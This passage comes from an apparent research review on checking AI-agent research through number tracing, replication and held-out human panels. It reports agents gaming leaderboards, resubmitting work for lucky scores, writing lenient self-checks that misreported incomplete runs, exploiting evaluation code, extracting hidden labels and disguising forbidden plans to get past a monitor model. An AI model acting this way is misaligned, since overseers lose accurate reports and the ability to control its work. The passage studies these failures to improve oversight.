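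Some papers reported a standard deviation as an average, or gave the result of a single run as the mean of three. One credited the proposed method with a score from the method it was supposed to beat. Another reported 1.57 as a measure of extra computing operations, but the only matching log line recorded that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

A simple search for the reported value misses most of these errors. In the labelled samples, it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the context of the number in the paper with the context of each matching value in the files. Its score is

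|C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| · |C|)

where C is the set of words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the label and location of the value in the file. One paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and a file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This pair scored 0.38. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored only 0.11.

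The checker certifies a number if it scores at least 0.12 and scores higher than ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. It certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and the human annotators had traced 78 of those (92%). It is much less useful for finding errors, because most of the numbers it did not certify were also traceable. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised far more of the traceable numbers, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven.

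Alfaqeeh and colleagues see misplaced numbers mainly as a record-keeping problem and recommend that agents insert results into papers directly from their files, which would probably prevent many of the errors. But a misplaced number can mislead a reader as badly as an invented one, and with an agent trained to satisfy reviewers, it would be useful to know whether the mistakes tend to make its own method look better.

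The text around accurate numbers may still be false. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes an example from its own preparation. Claude Fable 5, which was helping the author with the paper, presented accurate tables from the result files but made three unsupported claims about how the study worked. The author noticed because the claims were inconsistent with one another.

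### Runs that look sound in summary

An accurately reported number can also come from a run that went wrong. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, has described three research projects that it gave to teams of four to six Claude agents. The agents usually submitted a couple of hundred findings per project, and a leaderboard showed each finding's score on a hidden test. To find out what an agent was doing, the researchers copied its conversation partway through, asked the copy about its goals, and had another model rate how well its goals and behaviour matched what they wanted.

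In one project, the agents looked for ways to teach a model sets of artificial concepts. Scores rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well, but closer inspection showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had stopped using the public test and was optimising directly against the hidden one. A third had decided the hidden test was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions, hoping for a lucky score.

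The agents in another project had to gather evidence for a blog post, which a language model graded. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents had worked out that the grades were noisy and were resubmitting the same text until it scored well. They mostly kept doing this even after the researchers asked for better research. When the team repeated the project, the researcher dismissed the whole run as a failure, but inspection found some periods of real work. A summary can therefore understate the work done in a run as well as overstate it.

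The third project had the best outcome. The agents were trying to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training, and their methods reached the top score almost immediately. The agents then devised harder tests and used them to improve their methods. But their reports became so hard to understand that the researchers struggled to verify the work.

Tracing numbers would not have caught the repeated submissions, because each score was real. If ten equally good submissions differ only by normally distributed noise, the best will score about 1.5 standard deviations above their average, so a paper that reports only this score is accurate but misleading. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite similar behaviour in InnovationEval, a test by the research institute Epoch AI. Agents trained many near-identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in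 passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Epoch removed the selection that the rules didn't allow.

The full records reveal this kind of selection if they include every attempt. If an agent tries an analysis outside the logged environment or deletes the output, a checker may be unable to tell. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work for misconduct that is never logged.

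An agent can also produce misleading records without hiding anything. In one *Into the Unknown* submission, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of a mathematical function at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked its completed runs against the schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never happened. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 submissions in detail and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them.

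FARS addresses this problem by taking some of the record-keeping away from the agent. A separate program gives the agent one experiment at a time, checks that the output is complete, and saves it immediately. The system also links each computing job to an item in the research plan. These measures may help explain why FabScore could verify nearly all of FARS's claims.

Yet the FARS papers were not very good. Volunteer experts recruited by the system's developers reviewed 140 of them, with access to the code, logs and raw results. Their average rating was 3.17 out of 10, below the acceptance threshold of 6. They also reported integrity problems in 39 papers (28%), compared with 10% of the 30 papers that FabScore examined. The rates differ partly because the experts also looked for invented citations, false claims of novelty and badly designed experiments, which a check of the numbers isn't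 built to find.

A report can accurately describe research that was hardly worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. They completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers firmly rejected both results. Rerunning the agents' code would not have revealed two of their weaknesses, which were poor judgement about what merits publication and a failure to back out of dead ends.

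### Prompted agents and trained agents

None of these studies trained an agent on the approval of the reviewers who judged its papers. Most of the agents were general-purpose, instruction-following language models, often run within a program that organised their work, so the studies cannot separate the effects of RLHF from those of the models' other training. They show how often agents misreport their work, but not whether training on reviews makes misreporting more common or harder to detect.

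Some of the agents optimised for a score while they worked. AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory selected experiments using a built-in reward, and the Arcadia agents competed for places on a leaderboard. This resembles training because high-scoring work is kept, but the model does not change, so what an agent learns about its judge may not carry over to the next project.

Training could make fabrication worse if the reviewers saw only the paper, as CycleReviewer did. The AI reviewers at Agents4Science raised no concern about 86% of the fabricated claims. A policy trained on such reviews would earn nearly the same reward for inventing a plausible result as for running the experiment and reporting a real one.

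## Repeating the work independently

Tracing a paper's numbers to its logs can show that an experiment took place and produced those numbers, but not that the result would hold up if someone else did the work. Replication can test that in several ways.

A new team can write its own version of the method from the description. This may reveal bugs in the original code, steps missing from the paper, or faults in the program that measured success. Chandna and colleagues found the truncated stories in the RLHF experiment because they were trying to build on it. A team can also test the method on data the agent never had access to. If the agent tuned its method to quirks of one test set, or kept the luckiest of many attempts, the result should be weaker on the new data. Trying the method in a different setting, such as on a larger model, shows whether it depends on the conditions the agent developed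 it in. A failure in the new setting is harder to interpret, since the original claim may still be true in the original one.

Most of the agents in the examples below pursued high scores on automatic tests, not the approval of human reviewers. The examples show what happens to heavily optimised results when someone repeats the work, but not whether training agents on approval makes their results fare worse.

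### A speed-up that outsiders could not confirm

On 20 February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for speeding up kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a graphics processor. Language models proposed new versions of each kernel, software tested them for correctness and speed, and the best versions served as examples for the next round. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the system matched or beat the standard software on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speed-up on those tasks was 1.52 times, and a few kernels appeared to run at least 50 times faster.

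Sakana had already thrown out some results in which the system cheated by reusing the output of an earlier run, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, but it had missed another exploit. Outsiders examined the kernels and could not confirm the speed-ups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user with discovering the exploit. By 24 February, four days after the announcement, Sakana had admitted that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company apologised and promised to revise the paper and its results.

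Rerunning Sakana's evaluation code would probably have reproduced the false speed-ups, because the fault was in that code. Outsiders could instead time the kernels with their own code, because Sakana had released them. Few research claims can be checked as quickly as a kernel's speed.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues measured how much such exploits could matter. They ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. The benchmark had tested each kernel on a single input configuration, so they built a replacement that varies the inputs and starting conditions. The 1.49 does not correct the original 1.52, which was a median. A few false 50-fold speed-ups can greatly inflate an average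 but hardly move a median.

The false results remained in Sakana's archive after the apology. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) screens the archive before using it for comparison. For each of 59 problems, it uses the fastest kernel listed as correct that did not game the test.

### From a score of 0.97 to no clear gain

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an open problem in alignment research, weak-to-strong supervision. The task is to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as people might one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents tried to maximise the "performance gap recovered":

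PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's performance, s is the strong model's performance after learning from that teacher, and c is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

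However, the agents could submit predictions for the test set as often as they liked, and they exploited this. In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing the answer to one question and seeing whether the score rose. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the tests.

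The researchers then applied two of the agents' best methods to mathematics and coding datasets. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about twice the score of the best human-tuned method. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained predictions, which were much poorer for code.

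New data can also fail to expose a trick. When agents worked directly on the mathematics dataset, one found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model always choose that answer. Methods that exploited such patterns also did well on the separate test questions, which came from a different source or were harder, evidently because the patterns were present there too.

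To test one of the agents' methods more realistically, the team used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production system. Performance rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored only 0.78. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how the 0.97 method would do. The researchers also suspect that they applied the method badly, because they had the model choose between A and B in a single token, without reasoning first.

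The same team ran all of these tests. The tests are enough to catch a method that works on only one dataset, but mistakes in the team's understanding of the problem could affect every test. The team has released its code and data, so others can look for such mistakes.

### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

A follow-up in August 2026 included a test on hidden data from the start. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents develop training methods to reduce one kind of misbehaviour at a time in small open-weight models. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks and did not know that they would also be tested on a hidden one. They submitted trained models instead of predictions, which ruled out the label-extraction trick from April. The online version, *Automated Researchers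 Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, lists what was new in each hidden benchmark.

| Alignment failure | What was new in the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy: giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Another dataset, with pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks: obeying a disguised harmful request | An unseen type of disguise and another grading method |
| Prompt injection: obeying instructions hidden in data | An agent that uses tools |
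| Power seeking: harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Unseen games from the same benchmark |
| Deception: stating what the model "knows" to be false | Different incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination: claims that a source does not support | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Social bias: letting demographics drive what it writes | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
| Privacy violation: misusing personal information | A data-protection law absent from the visible tests |
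| Reward hacking: exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal | Choices in text adventures |
| Concealing uncertainty: answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

For all ten failures, the method with the highest visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Optimising against only one visible benchmark did not produce a method that carried over. The researchers then tried a leading method for each failure on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement persisted. They also ran Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and grades the responses. The methods reduced the misbehaviour in almost every comparison. Petri was the cleaner test because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to take further.

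The training that brought these improvements also made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop could be noise on its own, but a drop in all ten cases is unlikely to be chance. The study's check on general ability could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the humans never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct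 comparison. For deception, a chart in Anthropic's short account of the study shows the agents closing 85% of the gap to a perfect score and humans closing 20%. The human figure is the average of six proposals, and the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best of those six.

After the runs, Claude Opus 4.8 searched the records of 1,601 attempts for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases (2.4%), which the researchers excluded:

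- In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score.
- In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark.
- In 8, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the model that approved its code.

Some attempts belong to more than one group. Only one attempt, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught, and the monitor was the same model as the agents. The hidden benchmark offers some protection against cheating that the monitor missed, since luck on one set of tests should not carry over to another.

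In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. In this trial the agent was optimising the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

### What it costs to repeat a study

Replication is useful as a routine check only if it is cheap enough to apply to many results. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking one published social science study costs hundreds of dollars, even when the original code is available. Agents can now do a harder version of this check for much less.

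In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (April 2026), Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues gave agents the data and methods descriptions from 48 social-science papers, but not the code or results. The agents had to write the analysis themselves and fill in blank versions of the papers' tables. Depending on the agent, 78% to 91% of the regression coefficients it produced had the same sign as the original, compared with 68% for always guessing a positive sign. More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. A paper took 8 to 35 minutes on average and cost about $1 to $8. The most accurate agent was also the slowest and most expensive.

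A single failed replication is weak evidence against a paper. When Kohler and colleagues had two of the agents repeat 20 papers, the overall grade for a table seldom changed much, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs. Many discrepancies with the original results came from gaps in the papers' descriptions. For example, one paper did not specify which number in its data stood for the Democratic Party, and one agent assumed 100 while another correctly assumed 200.

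People had already reproduced all 48 papers from the original code. The study therefore measures how often agents recover a result known to follow from the data, not how often they would wrongly confirm one that doesn't. The second rate matters more for catching an agent that has learned to produce convincing errors.

Human teams provide a rough comparison. Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which had seven hours to reproduce published results from the original code and data. Teams without AI succeeded 94% of the time and teams assisted by ChatGPT 91%. Teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT succeeded only 37% of the time, but this was in 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. The teams without AI also found more major coding errors than the assisted ones. Success is much rarer when people collect new data. The Open Science Collaboration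 repeated 100 psychology studies and reported in 2015 that only 36% of the replications gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals.

Machine-learning experiments can be expensive to repeat, so a replicator often has to shrink them. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to do this. Faraday receives a paper with one results figure removed, and has 60 minutes and a seventh of a high-end graphics processor to recreate the figure by running its own experiment. It is a fairly small model that can delegate the programming to a larger one, GPT-5.5. On 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to the sciences, a field outside its training data, Faraday's average score was 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's when working alone.

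These scores grade the quality of an attempt, so they do not measure what share of the papers replicated. Faraday is also a reviewer-optimized agent, because the model judge that produced the scores also supplied its training reward. Human experts partly agreed with the judge. They examined 41 cases in which the judge strongly favored Faraday, and preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29. Falck and colleagues point out that this cannot show which agent people would prefer on average.

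The other agents' failures show how a replication can appear to succeed when it hasn't. One figure reported a test of whether a game-playing agent could learn skills and use them on new tasks. Claude wrote the skills by hand, including those needed for the new tasks, so its version tested neither ability. Replicators that know the expected answer also need checking. Agents in early versions of Kohler and colleagues' set-up often copied the published results, so the researchers hid those results from them.

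### When agreement is weak evidence

Copies of an agent are likely to share its mistakes, so confirmation by a copy is weaker evidence than confirmation by an independent replicator. Suppose half of an agent's claims are true, and a replicator confirms 80% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Then 89% of the confirmed claims are true. If shared assumptions lead the replicator to confirm 50% of the false claims, only 62% of the confirmed claims are true.

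Nobody in these studies measured how often copies share errors, but there is evidence that copies think alike. In the April study, agents without assigned starting points soon settled on similar ideas. In August, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The party-code example shows how a shared assumption can also hide a gap in a paper. An agent that happens to make the same choice the paper left unstated will match the paper's numbers, whether or not the choice was sensible.

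Using a model from another developer should help, though models trained on much the same literature may still share some blind spots. A person who writes the test without seeing the agent's code would be more independent, but slower and more expensive.

Some research has no result to repeat. If an agent argues that a training method will remain safe in far more capable models, a second agent can only say whether it finds the argument convincing, which amounts to another review. A research plan has the same problem, since testing it means doing the research. Even the August study covers only failures that already have benchmarks, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

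### Replication as a training reward

Faraday's training rewarded the agent for replicating published experiments, rather than for having its own work replicated. Its judge grades five things: how closely the new figure resembles the original, how well it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment is the one described, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it acted honestly. The first two favour agreement with the paper. That is reasonable for teaching an agent to carry out experiments from well-known papers, whose main findings are probably mostly sound, but it prepares the agent poorly for checking doubtful claims. In those cases, the most valuable outcome may be a careful report that the effect did not appear.

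Developers could instead reward a research agent when a separate replicator confirms its claims. This would make inventing results riskier for the agent, but the replicator would become one more reviewer to satisfy. The agent could raise its reward by making safe, obvious claims, or by describing its methods in ways that lead the replicator into the same mistake. If developers also rewarded the replicator for agreeing, the two could learn to confirm each other's errors. It would be safer to reward the replicator for correctly judging a mix of sound studies and studies with planted flaws. A second group of replicators, whose findings are never used in training, could check whether confirmed claims are still as likely to be true as before training.

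## Human evaluators kept apart from training

When an agent's work has no result to replicate, as with a research plan or a conceptual argument, developers can have it judged by human evaluators who were kept out of training. A reference panel is a group of such evaluators whose judgment developers treat as a better standard than the training reward, though not as infallible. A panel can expose an agent that has learned the quirks of particular reviewers, but it is much less likely to expose one that has learned to exploit mistakes most reviewers make.

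### Shared and individual errors

Suppose reviewer j rates output i. The rating is the sum of three parts:

y_ij = q_i + b_i + e_ij

Here q_i is the output's quality, b_i is the error shared by all reviewers, and e_ij is the error specific to reviewer j. For example, confident prose might raise every reviewer's rating, while a certain statistical method raises only one reviewer's. An agent trained on reviewer j's ratings can raise them by increasing any of these three terms. When new evaluators rate the same outputs, the gains from reviewer j's individual errors disappear. The gains from quality and shared errors remain, and the ratings alone are not enough to separate them.

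Suppose an agent writes 100 outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating, as Weng and colleagues did with CycleResearcher. Suppose also that quality has a variance of 1, the shared and individual errors each have a variance of 0.5, and all three are independent and normally distributed. The table shows how far the chosen output's quality is above that of a typical output, on average, in standard deviations of quality. In the first column, a single reviewer makes the choice. In the second, the developer averages the ratings of a great many reviewers, which is roughly what a reward model does when it learns from a large group.

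| | One reviewer chooses | Average of many reviewers chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from those who chose | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Rating from a large fresh panel | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| True quality | 1.8 | 2.0 |

A fresh panel removes half of the overstatement when there was only one original reviewer. With many original reviewers, their individual errors have already cancelled out, so the fresh panel gives the same rating they did, and both ratings are too high by 1.0. A developer who saw the ratings match might wrongly conclude that the agent had fooled nobody. The general-reward version of Wen and colleagues' experiment may be an example of this shared error, since a model trained on the votes of Chatbot Arena visitors misled a separate group of evaluators.

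### Why a larger panel helps so little

Let s² be the variance of one evaluator's total error, and r the correlation between two evaluators' errors on the same output. The shared part of the error then has variance rs², and the individual part has variance (1 − r)s². Averaging over n evaluators divides the individual part by n but leaves the shared part as it was, so the variance of the panel's mean error is

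s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

If each evaluator's error has a variance of 1 and any two evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average rating from a panel of three has an error variance of 0.67. A panel of nine has 0.56, compared with 0.11 if the nine made independent errors. No panel of such evaluators gets below 0.5, however large it is, while two evaluators with independent errors would reach 0.5. Recruiting evaluators with different backgrounds, methods or information is therefore usually better than recruiting more of the same kind.

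If training has exploited a shared error, the problem is worse than this variance suggests. The formula applies to errors that are as likely to lower a rating as to raise it, and these mostly cancel when a developer compares two agents over several hundred outputs. Training on approval stops them from cancelling, because it makes outputs more common when the shared error raises their ratings. The error then has a positive average, which neither more evaluators nor more outputs will reduce. If a developer repeated the selection in the table's second column a thousand times, the panel's average rating would settle very close to 3.1, which is still 1.0 too high.

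The correlation may also change. If training removes the errors that some reviewers catch, the remaining errors will be those that fool nearly everyone. The evaluators would then agree more often, and a developer could easily mistake this for greater reliability.

### From the same raters to new ones

In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained versions of the language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. Contractors from Scale AI supplied the ratings for training and also judged the finished models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) called using the same people for evaluation "perilous". A good result would show that the models had learned to satisfy the contractors, but not that the contractors' judgements captured what the researchers cared about. The models also had an incentive to exploit quirks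 of the rating process. The researchers published samples of the models' output so that readers could judge for themselves.

The researchers had reason to worry, because they agreed with the contractors less often than with one another. When picking the best of four outputs, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with the contractors only 38% of the time on the tone of story continuations and 46% on one of the summarising tasks.

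After training on 60,000 human judgements, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, which looks like an exploited shortcut. Contractors preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to those from a simple program that copied the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues point out that they asked contractors to penalise inaccuracy but did not ask them to penalise copying, and that some contractors checked for copied sentences to confirm quickly that a summary was accurate. A new group of contractors with the same instructions and the same habit would probably have approved of the copying too.

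Three years later, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test to produce training data for InstructGPT, and a separate group who produced none of it (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The held-out group preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors who produced the training data.

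Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well reward models predict the preferences of new people. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on data from four, and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of contractors in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. They conclude that InstructGPT was not simply overfitting to the people who trained it.

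That conclusion is sound for individual quirks. But the held-out contractors came from the same two suppliers as the training group, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training group. Groups this similar could easily share a preference for well-written wrong answers. In terms of the model above, the drop from 72.4% to 69.6% indicates how much the reward models had learned about particular people, but it does not estimate the shared error.

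### Experts who judge research

Experts should make smaller shared errors than contractors, at least in their own field. Several recent studies have used experts to judge research by AI agents, but of those described here, only the study by Goel and colleagues tested a policy that developers had trained on a reward for research quality. The policy learned to write research plans that satisfied rubrics. A copy of the original model provided the training reward by checking each plan against the rubric.

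Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts, ranging from graduate students to senior practitioners. For each of 100 research goals, three experts compared plans the model wrote before and after training, with 45 minutes allotted to each comparison. The researchers used this panel only once, at the end of the project, so they could not have tuned the training to please it.

| Criterion | Comparisons won by the trained model |
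|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The trained model did best on meeting requirements, which is close to what the rubrics rewarded, and worst on feasibility. The grader was supposed to penalise unnecessary cost and effort but was apparently poor at recognising them, so the plans became more complicated. Held-out evaluators can find this kind of fault, because the experts did not share the grader's weakness.

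The experts' average score for overall usefulness rose modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. All three experts preferred the same plan for 33 of the goals, and in 31 of these cases they chose the trained model's plan. If each expert had independently favoured the trained model with a probability of 70%, we would expect about 37 unanimous verdicts, 34 of them for the trained model. The experts therefore agreed that training had helped overall, but there is little sign that they agreed on which plans it had improved.

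Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were only forecasting which plan would lead to better results. A plan with more controls and detail may look better on paper than it would prove in practice. If most experts are too easily impressed by thoroughness, the study's results would show an improvement even if the plans were no better.

### Judges who know the answer

One way to reduce shared errors is to choose evaluators who have already worked on the same question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* does this with a method called shadow evaluation. Agents attempted the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the attempts. The agents could not look up the findings, and the graders had spent months learning where the difficulties were.

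The two questions came from papers submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The graders gave the persona paper a 2 and the tabular-data paper a 1 on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

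Both graders criticized the research itself and found the writing hard to follow. The persona paper's grader thought the traits under study seemed hand-picked and one of the measures was possibly circular. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the grader called "a huge leap".

The method has weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI agent had written the papers, may have favoured their own approach to the question, and were co-authors of the study that reports the grades. Two papers are also too few to support a general success rate. But the verdicts weren't borderline, and some of the faults were objective. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without review.

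These agents had not been trained to please the people who graded them. The researchers also searched the agents' code and logs and found no significant reward hacking. If anything, the agents readily gave up attractive claims and reported negative results. The grades therefore show that well-informed judges can recognise weak research when the agent presents it fairly openly. Judging work from a policy trained for months on the approval of similar experts would be a harder test.

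### Anonymous peer review

Conference reviewers are independent of the agent's developers, and they can judge a paper without knowing who or what wrote it. With the organisers' agreement, Sakana AI submitted three papers written by the second version of its AI Scientist to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the reviewers knew that three of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

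One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average threshold for acceptance. The other two scored below it. Sakana AI withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed beforehand, so the organisers never made a final decision and could still have rejected it.

Researchers had already chosen the papers with some care. They picked three of about 40 ideas that the system produced. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) explains that they then ran the system several times on each idea and submitted the best manuscript from each set. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed, not how often it would, which was a fairly easy target. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. If each of the three papers had a 30% chance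 of passing, the chance that at least one would pass was 66%.

The researchers inspected the successful paper themselves and found problems that the reviewers had apparently missed. About 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could make the results unreliable. Neither of the two reviews that Sakana AI had permission to publish mentions this. The paper also described its method in a way that could easily mislead readers into thinking it constrained the network's internal "hidden states", when it actually constrained the representation of the input. One reviewer made this mistake in their summary and gave the paper a 7. The other published review gave it a 6 with a confidence rating of 2, which the workshop's form defines as meaning that the reviewer quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

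Three more reviewers who read only the paper would probably have missed the overlap too. The shared error in this case comes from missing information, so giving the evaluators the code would help more than adding evaluators.

Peer review also often errs on individual papers. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Lu and colleagues treat one committee's 2021 decisions as correct. By that standard, the other committee accepted 17% of the papers that should have been rejected and rejected 52% of those that should have been accepted. A developer who submits many papers and announces only the acceptances can exploit this randomness without improving the agent. Sakana AI itself warns against a future in which the "sole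 purpose" of such systems is to pass peer review.

### A panel with narrower questions

Evaluators are likely to agree more often on questions with fairly definite answers. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked three experts whether AI-run social science studies were feasible with the available data, whether they had a credible way to identify causes, and whether their text matched their results. The same three experts judged all 280 runs. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, averaged 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

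The main experiment compared 100 unsupervised runs with 100 supervised ones, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the unsupervised runs, the model did everything from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In the supervised runs, fixed code handled the data and the statistics, and a person had to approve the question, the method for identifying causes, and publication. The panel found critical failures in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the supervised ones.

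The way Zhu and colleagues counted failures makes the comparison less striking. They recorded a success if the person in charge refused to publish a flawed paper, because the flaw had gone no further. The panel judged that 35% of the supervised studies lacked a credible way to identify causes, compared with 69% of the unsupervised ones. At least 19 of the 100 supervised runs must therefore have had this flaw without counting as failures. Supervision seems to have about halved the number of weak designs, and people then stopped many of the weak papers that remained. Both effects are valuable, but only the first means the research itself was better.

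The experts were not told which runs were supervised, but they could sometimes have worked it out, because a record that ended with a person refusing to publish could only have come from a supervised run. Knowing this might have affected their other ratings.

A smaller experiment of 80 runs tested the two parts of the supervision, human approval and fixed code, separately. The failure rate was 20% with both, 35% with only fixed code, 45% with only human approval, and 70% with neither. Each figure is based on only 20 runs, so the difference between 20% and 35% is three runs. That difference also depends on the same way of counting, since only runs with human approval could end in a refusal.

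### How far experts agree

Judging which research is worth doing is much less definite, and experts differ widely about it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton measured this disagreement for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then scored the proposals, with four assigned to each question. The four first scored alone, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores.

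Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. The researcher could not have persuaded these two to agree, so the comparison is a fair test of whether discussion improves judgement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
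| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Two researchers choosing at random would agree half the time, so the initial 53% agreement is barely better than chance. Discussion did not increase agreement overall. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgements that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion, and those made up less than a fifth of the total.

Larger panels can compensate for some of this disagreement. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, 53% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers. Two separate panels of nine such researchers would then prefer the same proposal about 66% of the time, so the verdict on about a third of the pairs would still depend on who was on the panel. This agreement measures only the panels' consistency, and a bias they shared would increase it.

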